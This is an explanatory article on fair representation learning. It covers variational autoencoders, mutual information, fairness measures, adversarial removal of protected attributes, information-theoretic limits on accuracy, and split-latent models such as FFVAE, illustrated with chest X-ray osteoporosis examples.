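# Fair representations with separate target, protected and shared latent subspaces

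## Latent representations, protected attributes and measures of fairness

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that turns data into compact numerical codes, which a model can use for prediction without depending on a characteristic such as sex, age or race. In medical imaging, for example, a classifier can screen ordinary chest X-rays for osteoporosis, the loss of bone density that makes fractures likely. *Real-World Validation of an AI-Based Opportunistic Osteoporosis Risk Stratification Tool* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested one such product, which Taiwan's regulator has licensed. The disease is more common in women. A Taiwanese survey cited in the paper found it in 41.17% of women and 22.57% of men over 50.

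The same X-ray also reveals the patient's sex. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, took a chest X-ray model whose training included no explicit information about sex, and fitted a simple classifier to its internal features. On a balanced set of 480 X-rays this classifier told women from men with an AUC of 0.92. (The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen woman's image gets a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man's, so 0.5 is guessing.)

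An osteoporosis classifier can therefore improve its average accuracy by raising the risk score of every woman and lowering that of every man. Some men with thin bones then go undiagnosed because they are men. In the usual notation, osteoporosis is the target attribute Y, which the model is meant to predict, and sex is the protected attribute A, on which the prediction should not unfairly depend. Deleting the sex field from the patient's record does not help much, since the model can still infer sex from the image. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call features that reveal a protected attribute in this way redundant encodings.

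A stronger remedy is to train the model on a representation that contains no information about A. But some evidence about bone also correlates with sex, and removing all information about sex discards that evidence too. Park, Hwang and colleagues describe this dilemma in *Learning Disentangled Representation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification via Fairness-aware Information Alignment*, a 2021 conference paper. Predictions become unfair if the overlapping information is kept with the target information, but the model loses something useful if that information is removed along with the protected information. Their method gives the overlap its own subspace, the shared latent z_m, alongside a target latent z_t and a protected latent z_p.

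### Encoders, decoders and the variational autoencoder

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input x, such as the pixels of an X-ray, into a much shorter list of numbers z, the latent code. The latent space is the set of all such codes, and a subspace, in the models discussed here, is a block of the code's coordinates. A decoder rebuilds the input from the code. A downstream classifier is a separate, usually small model that predicts Y from z or some blocks of it. If the classifier receives only z, it cannot use information about sex that z lacks, which is why much of the work on fairness focuses on the code.

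Most of the split models build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013). Its encoder maps each input to a probability distribution over latent codes, rather than to a single code as in an ordinary autoencoder.

1. The encoder maps x to a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code. Together these define a Gaussian distribution q_φ(z|x), where φ stands for the encoder's weights.
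2. The program draws random noise ε from a standard Gaussian and computes z = μ + σε, coordinate by coordinate. Because all the randomness sits in ε, z is an ordinary function of μ and σ, and the program can calculate how a small change in the encoder's weights would change the outcome. This is the "reparameterization trick", which Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, regard as perhaps the framework's greatest contribution.
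3. The decoder, with weights θ, maps z to a distribution p_θ(x|z) over possible inputs. The more probable the original x is under that distribution, the better the reconstruction.
4. The program adjusts φ and θ together so as to raise the objective below, averaged over a small batch of inputs. In the 2013 experiments a batch of 100 with one noise draw per input was enough.

The objective for a single input is

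$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term increases as reconstruction improves. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's distribution for an input and a fixed prior p(z), a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. For Gaussians the penalty has a closed form, ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) per coordinate. If the encoder gives every input μ = 0 and σ = 1 in some coordinate, the penalty for that coordinate is zero, but the coordinate carries no information about the input. Moving the mean to 2 and reducing σ to 0.5 for a particular input makes the coordinate informative about that input and raises the penalty to about 2.3.

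The two terms conflict, so the encoder has to prioritise the information that helps reconstruction most. The objective is also called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because it never exceeds log p_θ(x), the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the input. A common variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the penalty by a number β greater than 1, which pushes the coordinates towards independence but makes reconstruction somewhat worse.

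Park and colleagues keep this objective and write the code as three blocks, z = (z_t, z_p, z_m). The objective doesn't include sex or disease, so a VAE trained on the ELBO alone will spread information about both across the coordinates in whatever way suits reconstruction. Sorting that information into the right blocks requires extra terms in the objective. Those terms, and most of the arguments about whether they succeed, are based on three quantities from information theory.

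### Mutual information and total correlation

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

$$I(U;V) = \sum_{u,v} p(u,v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

If two fair coins are tossed separately, each of the four outcomes has probability ¼. This equals ½ × ½, so every logarithm in the mutual information is zero and the coins share 0 bits. If the coins are taped together so that they always land alike, only two outcomes remain. Each has probability ½, twice the ¼ that independence would give, so the coins share log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

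Conditional mutual information is the same quantity once a third variable W is known:

$$I(U;V\mid W) = \sum_{u,v,w} p(u,v,w)\,\log_2 \frac{p(u,v\mid w)}{p(u\mid w)\,p(v\mid w)}$$

Suppose the coins are no longer taped together but tossed separately, and a bystander announces only whether they match. Without the announcement, the mutual information between the coins is 0 bits. Given the announcement, either coin determines the other, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

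Total correlation extends the idea to several variables at once. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if all were independent:

$$TC(U_1,\dots,U_n) = D_{KL}\Big(p(u_1,\dots,u_n)\,\Big\|\,\prod_i p(u_i)\Big)$$

For the two coins and the announcement, four combinations each occur with probability ¼, whereas full independence would give each a probability of ⅛, so the total correlation is 1 bit. Yet any two of the three variables are independent. A model with three latent blocks therefore needs total correlation, because checking the blocks in pairs could miss a dependence that appears only when all three are considered together.

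Conditioning can also make a dependence disappear, which matters more in the medical case. Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of women and men, 40% of the women and 20% of the men have osteoporosis, and a code records only the true diagnosis. The code carries about 0.035 bits about sex, because a patient with the disease is more likely to be a woman, but it carries none among patients with the same diagnosis, so I(z;A) > 0 and I(z;A|Y) = 0. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit for auditing medical imaging models, uses the conditional measure to define a shortcut as information about A in a representation beyond what Y explains.

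### Three measures of fairness

Fairness measures apply to predictions rather than codes. In the same imaginary clinic, with 100 women and 100 men, a classifier flags some patients for a bone scan.

| | Ill and flagged (true positives) | Ill and missed (false negatives) | Healthy and flagged (false positives) | Healthy and cleared (true negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 32 | 8 | 12 | 48 |
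| 100 men | 12 | 8 | 8 | 72 |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions, P(Ŷ=1|A=0) = P(Ŷ=1|A=1), where Ŷ is the prediction. The classifier flags 44 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men, a gap of 24 percentage points.

Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate, here the share of ill people the classifier detects, to be equal across groups. The classifier detects 32 of 40 ill women (80%) and 12 of 20 ill men (60%), a gap of 20 percentage points.

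Equalized odds also requires equal true negative rates. The classifier correctly classifies 48 of 60 healthy women (80%) and 72 of 80 healthy men (90%). Park and colleagues score equalized odds as the average of the gaps in true positive and true negative rates, ½(20 + 10) = 15 points. Hardt and colleagues use false positive rates instead, which is equivalent because the false positive rate is one minus the true negative rate.

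These measures can disagree. A perfect classifier would flag 40 women and 20 men in this clinic, satisfying equal opportunity and equalized odds but missing demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it can rule out a perfect classifier, as it does here, and because it does not constrain who is flagged within each group. In a toy example from Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, a model predicts illness equally often for both sexes but is right for 3 in 5 men and only 3 in 10 women.

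Demographic parity holds when I(Ŷ;A) = 0, and equalized odds holds when I(Ŷ;A|Y) = 0. If a code contains no information about A, every classifier that uses only that code therefore satisfies demographic parity. None of these classifiers can be perfect when disease rates differ between groups, because a perfect classifier's predictions would then depend on A.

In medicine, the choice of fairness measure usually depends on which error is harmful. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compare groups by the share of ill patients a model misses, which amounts to testing for equal opportunity. For the label "No Finding", they compare false positives instead, because a false positive there means sending an ill patient home as healthy.

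### Small gaps and poor accuracy

All three measures compare groups with each other but do not reflect how good the predictions are. If the classifier in the table were replaced with one that predicts every patient is healthy, both groups would have a positive rate of 0%, a true positive rate of 0% and a true negative rate of 100%. Every gap would be zero, yet all 60 ill patients would go undiagnosed. Hardt and colleagues note that any constant prediction satisfies equalized odds in this way. Overall accuracy does not reliably reveal the problem either, because this classifier is still right for 60% of the women and 80% of the men.

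Milder cases appear in published results. In one experiment, Park and colleagues predicted from face photographs whether a person was under 35, with gender as the protected attribute and a training set deliberately skewed by gender. A classifier using an ordinary VAE code reached 60.7% accuracy, with an equal opportunity gap of 24.6 points and an equalized odds gap of 29.8. Their three-part model cut the gaps to 2.0 and 2.9, but its accuracy was 54.1% on a balanced test set, where guessing would give 50%. It recognized fewer than half of the under-35s of either gender. The other methods designed to separate or remove information did no better than 54.7%, so the low accuracy is not unique to the three-part design. Still, a two-point gap is weak evidence that a classifier is usable when it performs this badly for both groups.

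A fairness gap can also close because results get worse for the better-off group. In the clinic, if a change to the classifier reduced the number of ill women it detected from 32 to 24, the women's true positive rate would fall to the men's 60%. Equal opportunity would then hold exactly, but eight more women would go undiagnosed and no man would be better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, argue that it is rarely justifiable in practice, and propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group. A fairness gap is therefore hard to interpret without each group's rates.

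### Probes

Fairness measures evaluate only predictions, so they cannot show whether sex is still present in a code, or in which block. Researchers test this with a probe, a new classifier trained to predict A from the codes of the frozen encoder. The 0.92 for sex in chest X-rays came from a linear probe, a logistic regression on the model's next-to-last layer. The same method identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while three radiologists did barely better than guessing on the same images. A probe on one block of a split code tests for leakage, meaning information in a subspace that was meant to exclude it.

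A successful probe shows that the representation contains information about the protected attribute. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a linear probe can miss what a more flexible one would find, and a probe trained on few examples can miss a lot. Accuracy also has to be compared with the right baseline. If 70% of the patients are women, a probe that is right 70% of the time may have found nothing. Where disease rates differ by sex, a probe can predict sex better than chance even from a code that records only the diagnosis. Probing separately among ill and healthy patients avoids this second problem.

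Yang and colleagues point out in their 2024 study that a downstream classifier may ignore the coordinates from which a probe predicts sex, so finding an attribute in a representation does not show that the classifier uses it. They trained many chest X-ray models with different settings and measured how well a probe could recover an attribute from each model and how large that model's fairness gap was. The correlation between the two was 0.82 for age and the "No Finding" label. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* turns the same comparison into a formal test. Such a correlation is decent evidence that the models use what they encode, but it describes a whole family of models, and any single one could be an exception.

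## What is lost when the protected attribute is removed

If a model uses information about sex that a probe can find in its code, one response is to train the encoder until no probe can find it. This approach, plain removal, aims for a single code z that contains no information about the protected attribute A. The most common version trains a second classifier to predict A from z, while training the encoder to make that prediction fail.

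### Adversarial removal and gradient reversal

The method comes from domain adaptation, training a model on one kind of data, such as synthetic images, and using it on another, such as photographs. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted features with the same distribution in both kinds of data. In fairness work, groups of people take the place of the two kinds of data. An encoder maps x to z, a target classifier predicts Y from z, and an adversary predicts the protected attribute A, also from z. Training repeats four steps on small batches of examples.

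1. The encoder computes the codes and both classifiers make their predictions. The program calculates a loss for each, L_Y and L_A, which is higher when the predictions are worse.
2. The program computes the gradients, meaning how much each loss would change if each weight increased slightly.
3. It adjusts the target classifier to reduce L_Y and the adversary to reduce L_A, so the adversary gets better at finding whatever information about A remains in the code.
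4. It adjusts the encoder to reduce L_Y − λL_A. This favours codes from which Y is easy to predict and A is hard to predict, and the number λ sets the relative weight of the two aims.

Steps 3 and 4 change L_A in opposite directions, which standard training software does not do by itself. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the code forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back to the encoder, so ordinary training can update all three networks at once.

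λ determines whether training keeps a feature that helps with both predictions. Suppose raising one encoder weight puts more information about bone texture into the code. This reduces L_Y at a rate of 0.3 and, because bone texture differs between the sexes, L_A at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 0.2, the encoder's loss falls at a rate of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so training raises the weight. With λ = 1, the loss rises at a rate of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so training lowers the weight and the feature starts to disappear from the code. The penalty depends only on how well the feature predicts sex, so it is just as large when the feature is direct evidence of disease.

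Training has succeeded, in principle, when the adversary does no better than guessing, though a stronger probe may still recover A.

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) still used gradient reversal in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, building it into a model that makes predictions for a new table of data from a few labelled rows, without further training. They trained the model on synthetic tasks, each with a randomly chosen column as the protected attribute. On 120 tasks from US census surveys, it improved fairness measures by 32–75% over the strongest ordinary model of this type, but lost 2–11% in accuracy.

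### Divergence penalties and linear projection

Some methods replace the adversary with a term in the loss that measures how far the distribution of codes for one group is from the distribution for another. *FADES* (Jang and Wang) lists KL divergence, maximum mean discrepancy and distance covariance among the measures in use. These methods don't train a second network, but the conflict between the two aims is the same.

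Linear projection modifies the codes of a trained encoder. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) fits a linear classifier to predict A, deletes the latent direction it uses, and repeats until no linear classifier can predict A. A later method, LEACE, achieves this in one calculation and changes the codes as little as possible. Removal succeeds when every coordinate of the new code has zero covariance with A.

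Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added a second condition, that the covariance between the code and Y stay unchanged. They proved that this often makes no difference to accuracy. If two projections delete the same directions and a linear classifier is then refitted without regularization (a penalty on large weights), its predictions are identical, so the loss of accuracy depends only on which directions are deleted. Their method can still help when the refitting uses regularization, or when refitting is impractical, as in a large language model.

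*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that a nonlinear classifier can often still recover A after a linear projection. The limits below assume complete removal, so they don't strictly apply to a projected code that still contains nonlinear traces of A.

### How much information about the target can survive

The limits require one more quantity. The entropy H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) is the average number of bits needed to learn Y, and H(Y|A) is the average number still needed by someone who knows A. The difference between them is the mutual information I(Y;A). If Z is independent of A, then

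$$I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;Y,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y\mid A) = I(Z;Y\mid A) \le H(Y\mid A) = H(Y) - I(Y;A)$$

The first step holds because Z carries at least as much information about Y and A together as about Y alone. The chain rule for mutual information then splits this joint information into two terms. The first is the information Z carries about A, which is zero because Z and A are independent. The second is the information Z carries about Y once A is known, which cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains in Y given A.

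A more extreme clinic than the one above has 100 women, of whom 80 are ill, and 100 men, of whom 20 are ill. With A = 1 for women and Y = 1 for illness, P(Y=1|A=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1|A=0) = 0.2. Half of all patients are ill, so H(Y) = 1 bit. Within either sex the entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits, so I(Y;A) = 0.278 bits. A code with no information about sex can therefore carry at most 0.722 of the 1 bit of information about the disease.

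This ceiling is correct but too generous. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, derived the exact maximum for a binary target and a binary attribute, assuming that the input fully determines both:

$$\max_{Z:\,I(Z;A)=0} I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - \Delta \cdot H(A)$$

Here Δ is the gap in base rates, the difference between the groups in the share of people with Y = 1. In the example Δ is 0.6 and H(A) is 1 bit, so only 0.4 bits can survive. A code with three values reaches this maximum:

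| | Code value 1 | Code value 2 | Code value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 20 ill | 20 healthy | 60 ill |
| 100 men | 20 ill | 20 healthy | 60 healthy |

Each value of the code is equally common among women and men, so the code contains no information about sex. Values 1 and 2 determine the diagnosis for 40% of patients. Value 3 is shared by 60 ill women and 60 healthy men, so the code predicts their diagnosis no better than chance.

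The table also shows why the first ceiling is so high. Anyone who knows the patient's sex can always read the diagnosis from the code, because value 3 means "ill" for a woman and "healthy" for a man. The code therefore carries 0.722 bits about the disease given sex, but a downstream classifier that receives only the code cannot use 0.322 of those bits.

The difference between the two ceilings matters more when the base rates are closer together. In the earlier clinic, where 40% of women and 20% of men had osteoporosis, H(Y) is 0.881 bits and I(Y;A) is only 0.035 bits. Judging by the first ceiling, removing sex would lose about 4% of the information. The exact formula gives a loss of 0.2 bits, or 23%.

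The opposite extreme is a code that keeps everything about Y. Zhao and colleagues proved that such a code must contain at least I(Y;A) bits about the protected attribute, which is 0.278 bits in the 80/20 clinic. A code that records only the diagnosis contains exactly that much. Intermediate trade-offs are also possible. If a program used the diagnosis code for a random half of patients and the three-value code for the rest, and recorded which it had used, the combined code would contain 0.7 bits about the disease and 0.139 bits about sex. Recent theory has begun to study partial removal in more detail. For example, *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) allows a limited dependence on A instead of none.

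For a continuous target Y, such as bone density, Zhao and colleagues measure the loss in terms of explained variance. If the correlation between Y and the protected attribute A is 0.5, a code that cannot be used to predict A, in their sense, loses at least 0.5², or a quarter, of the variance in Y that it could otherwise explain.

### How many errors demographic parity forces

Bits are hard to translate into missed diagnoses. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a limit in terms of error rates. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the gap in base rates:

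$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \ge |P(Y=1\mid A=1) - P(Y=1\mid A=0)|$$

Parity means that the classifier flags the same share r of each group, so it flags 100r women and 100r men. Of the 100 women, 80 are ill, so the classifier makes at least |80 − 100r| mistakes among them. Of the 100 men, 20 are ill, so it makes at least |20 − 100r| mistakes among them. For any r, these two bounds add up to at least 60. The group error rates therefore sum to at least 0.6, and because the groups are the same size, the average error is at least 30%.

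The three-value code reaches this limit. If the classifier treats value 3 as "ill", it wrongly flags 60 healthy men, and if it treats value 3 as "healthy", it misses 60 ill women. It makes no other errors in either case. Under demographic parity, a classifier can be right at most 70% of the time, even with a perfect X-ray, whereas one that ignored the X-ray and called all the women ill and all the men healthy would be right 80% of the time.

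Under the theorem, at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more, but the theorem does not otherwise determine how the errors are split between the groups. Overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in a small group. With 900 women and 100 men, and the same disease rates as before, a classifier that flags 80% of each group could be wrong about only 6% of patients overall but 60% of the men.

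Approximate parity lowers the limit by the size of the gap it allows. If the classifier may flag women more often than men by 20 percentage points, the errors must sum to at least 0.4 instead of 0.6. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) proves a similar result for continuous predictions. In both settings, the limit disappears when Y is independent of A.

These errors are all measured against the recorded labels. If doctors have underdiagnosed one group, part of the gap in base rates is an artefact, and some of the "errors" that parity forces are corrections. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) tested this on synthetic data with known true outcomes. A fair decision policy did worse than an unconstrained one when scored on the biased labels, but about equally well when scored on the true outcomes, with much less discrimination. True outcomes are rarely available for real patients, so it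 is hard to know how much of a measured loss comes from biased labels.

### The cost depends on the fairness condition

As in the earlier clinic, a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds but misses demographic parity, here by 60 percentage points. Equalized odds alone therefore doesn't require removing all information about sex from the code. The diagnosis-only code carries 0.278 bits about sex overall, but it is sufficient because it carries none among patients with the same diagnosis. A training method can encourage this by penalizing the code's dependence on sex separately among ill and healthy patients.

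Equalized odds doesn't reduce accuracy here only because the classifier is perfect. If the X-ray were useless, the most accurate classifier would call all women ill and all men healthy. It would be right 80% of the time, but would detect every ill woman and no ill men. A classifier with no evidence other than sex can satisfy equalized odds only by ignoring sex too, which lowers its accuracy to 50%. Real X-rays fall between these extremes, so equalized odds could reduce accuracy in this clinic by anywhere from 0 to 30 percentage points, depending on how informative the image is.

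Requiring both demographic parity and equalized odds loses much more accuracy than requiring either alone. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) includes a bound for classifiers with equal error rates across groups. Such a classifier flags a share FPR + b(TPR − FPR) of a group with base rate b, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If base rates differ, these shares can be equal only when TPR = FPR, so the classifier flags ill and healthy patients equally often. In the 80/20 clinic, its error rate is then 50%. The error rate could be as low as 30% with demographic parity alone and 0% with equalized odds alone.

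Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the lowest possible error for a chosen fairness condition and tolerance. Without a fairness condition, the most accurate classifier flags everyone whose probability of Y = 1 is at least ½. Under a fairness condition, it uses a different threshold for each group. For demographic parity and two groups of equal size, the thresholds are ½ + λ and ½ − λ, where λ now stands for the size of the adjustment. Their program searches for the λ that brings the gap within the tolerance. It needs only each person's probability and group label. The paper compares fair-training algorithms on Adult, a standard benchmark for predicting from US census records whether someone earns over $50,000. All the algorithms had higher error than the estimated optimum at the same level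 of unfairness.

Sharma and colleagues' optimal classifier uses the protected attribute to choose the threshold. The three-value code also depends on sex, because value 3 means opposite things for women and men. So an encoder that removes sex with as little loss as possible generally has to infer sex first.

### Losses that a better design can recover

The limits described so far follow from the relationship between Y and A, and no architecture can avoid them. Plain removal often loses more information than these limits require. Suppose men have denser bones than women on average, but the spread within each sex is the same. Bone density then predicts sex, and an encoder trained with a strong adversarial penalty may drop it altogether. The encoder could instead have kept each patient's density relative to the average for their sex, which contains no information about sex and still helps to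 identify who is ill.

Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, separate these losses with two curves. The first shows the best trade-off that the relationship between Y and A permits when the code isn't limited to what can be computed from the inputs. The second shows the best trade-off that a model can learn from the inputs. A better architecture or training method can move a model up to the second curve, but moving closer to the first requires more informative data, such as sharper scans. They estimated the curves for several datasets and compared them with existing fair representation methods and over 1,000 pretrained models. Most were far from even the second curve, which suggests that much of the loss in practice is avoidable.

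A shared latent can help only with this avoidable part. If z_t and a cleaned z_m together contain no information about sex, a classifier that uses them is subject to the same limits as any other, and it still gets at least 30% of patients wrong in the 80/20 clinic. A model that does better either retains some information about sex or was tested on data with a smaller gap in base rates.

Results on Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, illustrate how large the avoidable part can be. The base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. Zhao and Gordon trained an ordinary network and then added an adversary at several strengths. Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested a linear version of the three-part idea in *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*. They separated directions that predict only Y from directions that predict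 both Y and A, then added the shared ones back step by step. In simulations, this reduced the error but widened the gap between groups.

| Method on Adult | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Gordon, no removal | 84.3% | 18.9 |
| Zhao and Gordon, adversary at strength 5 | 83.4% | 3.2 |
| Zhao and Gordon, adversary at strength 50 | 79.9% | 2.8 |
| Shi and colleagues, logistic regression | 84.9% | 17.4 |
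| Shi and colleagues, adversarial baseline | 76.5% | 12.5 |
| Shi and colleagues, INLP | 68.3% | 4.2 |
| Shi and colleagues, their own method | 76.9% | 3.8 |
| Always predicting "no" | about 75% | 0 |

In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, the adversary at strength 5 eliminated most of the parity gap and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Increasing the strength to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points but narrowed the gap by only another 0.4. The stronger adversary may have removed more information about gender from the code than this classifier's predictions show.

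Shi and colleagues report that their method has the best accuracy among the fairness methods they compared. However, INLP does worse than always predicting "no" on both accuracy and parity, so a trade-off with parity can't explain its lost accuracy. Shi and colleagues' method beats that constant prediction by only about two points, and Zhao and Gordon's plain adversary had both higher accuracy and a smaller gap. The comparison is rough because the two experiments prepared the data differently, but a difference of more than six points is hard to explain by that alone. The adversarial baseline in the newer paper was probably far from the best that plain removal can do. Any claim that a split representation recovers lost accuracy depends on how well the plain removal baseline was tuned.

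## Splitting the latent space in two

Simply removing the protected attribute from the code conflicts with how an autoencoder trains. The decoder needs information about a patient's sex to rebuild the X-ray, but the encoder has to leave that information out of the code. Splitting the code in two avoids this conflict. The encoder puts information about the protected attribute into a protected latent z_p and the rest into a target latent z_t. The decoder uses both, while the downstream classifier receives only z_t.

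*Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) presents a model of this kind, the flexibly fair variational autoencoder (FFVAE). Its protected latent, b, has one coordinate for each protected attribute, so b₁ might stand for sex and b₂ for age group. The remaining, non-sensitive part of the code is z. The encoder trains without a target label, so the same code can serve several prediction tasks.

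### The FFVAE objective

Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z,b|x)}\big[\log p(x|z,b) + \alpha \log p(a|b)\big] - \gamma\, D_{KL}\Big(q(z,b)\,\Big\|\,q(z)\prod_j q(b_j)\Big) - D_{KL}\big(q(z,b|x)\,\|\,p(z,b)\big)$$

The reconstruction term and the final penalty come from the ordinary VAE. The term weighted by α, called predictiveness, trains each b_j to predict its own attribute a_j. The model computes the probability that a_j = 1 as 1/(1 + e^(−b_j)), which is 88% when b_j = 2 and 12% when b_j = −2. The term weighted by γ is the total correlation between z and the individual b's. Coordinates within z may still depend on one another, because nobody needs to remove them separately.

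Total correlation is hard to compute directly because it involves the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. FFVAE estimates it with a discriminator, a method taken from an earlier model, FactorVAE.

1. The encoder computes codes for a batch of inputs.
2. The program copies the codes and shuffles each block separately across the batch. A shuffled code might combine the z of one patient with the b₁ of another and the b₂ of a third. Each block keeps its own distribution, but any dependence between blocks disappears.
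3. The discriminator learns to tell original codes from shuffled ones, and outputs the probability d that a code is original.
4. The average of log₂ d/(1 − d) over the original codes estimates the total correlation in bits. The program adjusts the encoder to reduce it, then returns to step 1.

With the two coins taped together, each matching pair is twice as common among the original codes as among the shuffled ones. An ideal discriminator therefore outputs d = 2/3 for the originals, and the estimate is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which is correct. But a discriminator too weak to detect the pattern would output 1/2 for everything, and the estimate would be 0 bits when the correct value is still 1.

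### Adapting one code to several attributes

After training, a user who needs demographic parity for sex deletes b₁ or replaces it with random noise. A user who needs parity for every combination of sex and age group deletes b₁ and b₂. With three protected attributes, there are seven possible sets of attributes to remove, and plain removal would need a separate encoder for each. FFVAE needs the protected labels only during training, which is useful where the law or patients' reluctance makes those labels hard to collect.

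Deleting b₁ removes all information about sex only if b₁ determines sex completely and the rest of the code is independent of b₁. Independence alone is not enough. Suppose an attribute is present only when two separate coin tosses both land heads, and b₁ records one toss while z records the other. Then b₁ and z are independent, but z still helps to predict the attribute. Adding noise doesn't solve this problem either. *FairNVT* (2026) applies noise to the protected part of an image model's code, but its proposition guarantees independence only if the other part is already independent of the attribute.

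### Experiments with FFVAE

Creager and colleagues froze each trained encoder, deleted the relevant coordinates and trained a small neural network to predict a target the encoder had never seen. They then plotted accuracy against the demographic parity gap for many settings of α and γ. The baselines included β-VAE and FactorVAE, which don't use protected labels. For these, they deleted whichever coordinates correlated most with the protected attributes.

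The synthetic dataset, DSpritesUnfair, contains 64 × 64-pixel images of white shapes on a black background, sampled so that shape and horizontal position correlate. The target was horizontal position, and the protected attributes were shape and scale. For scale, which doesn't correlate with position, every model had high accuracy and a small gap. For shape, FFVAE removed almost all of the gap with little loss of accuracy, while no baseline reduced it by more than about 5 percentage points.

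They also deleted the shape coordinate from the code and probed the rest for shape. For comparison, they trained a classifier to predict shape from the true values of the other factors, such as position and rotation. With a large α, the probe did worse than this classifier. A good probe should do at least as well if the code preserves all the other factors, so FFVAE had probably lost some information about position along with shape.

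The results on real data were weaker. Communities & Crime contains about 120 statistics on each of 1,994 US neighbourhoods. The target was violent crime per person, and the protected attributes were the share of Black residents, their average income and the share of residents who spoke English poorly. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the baselines, but not for every combination of attributes. Creager and colleagues note that the three attributes correlate with one another, and that earlier work offered little guidance on correlated attributes.

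CelebA has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 labels each. The target was heavy makeup, and the protected attributes were "chubby", "eyeglasses" and "male". Neither FFVAE nor β-VAE was consistently better, and for one subgroup, people labelled neither chubby nor wearing eyeglasses, FFVAE found no solution with a small gap. The discriminator didn't scale to this dataset, so the experiment used a biased statistical estimate of total correlation instead. Classifiers trained on the encoder's means, without the usual random noise, were more accurate but had much larger gaps. This suggests the noise was hiding protected information that the encoder hadn't removed.

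### Other ways to keep the parts separate

*Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations* (Sarhan, Navab and colleagues, 2020) replaced the total correlation penalty with a different prior for each part. In two dimensions, the prior for z_t is centred on (1, 0) and the prior for z_p on (0, 1). These means are orthogonal, which the paper treats as a proxy for independence. It is a poor proxy because two codes can always be orthogonal and still reveal each other completely, as when z_t = (u, 0) and z_p = (0, u). An encoder can also satisfy the shifted priors by adding a constant to every code, without changing the information in it.

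The method therefore also needs an entropy loss, which trains the encoder until a classifier given only z_t assigns equal probability to every value of the protected attribute. Sarhan and colleagues tested the components separately. On four of their five datasets, neither alone noticeably reduced leakage compared with training two classifiers side by side. They concluded that orthogonality alone does not enforce independence.

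Their results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, show how much protected information the target itself can carry. The target was whether the object was living, and the "protected" attribute was its exact class. An ordinary classifier reached 97.8% accuracy on the target, and a probe on its code identified the class 23.4% of the time. With the split, these figures fell to 97.3% and 19.1%. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, but a probe given only whether the object is living can reach 20%, because six of the classes are animals and four are vehicles. TheMethod had therefore removed almost all the leakage it could without losing information about the target.

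*Guided Variational Autoencoder for Disentanglement Learning* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses adversaries instead. Its model, Guided-VAE, reserves one coordinate for each labelled attribute. One classifier predicts the attribute from its reserved coordinate, and the encoder learns to make that prediction more accurate. A second classifier predicts the same attribute from all the other coordinates, and the encoder learns to make that prediction less accurate. If the labels include both disease and sex, the adversaries remove sex from the disease coordinate and disease from the sex coordinate. DTS, a baseline in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026), applies the same principle to two attributes.

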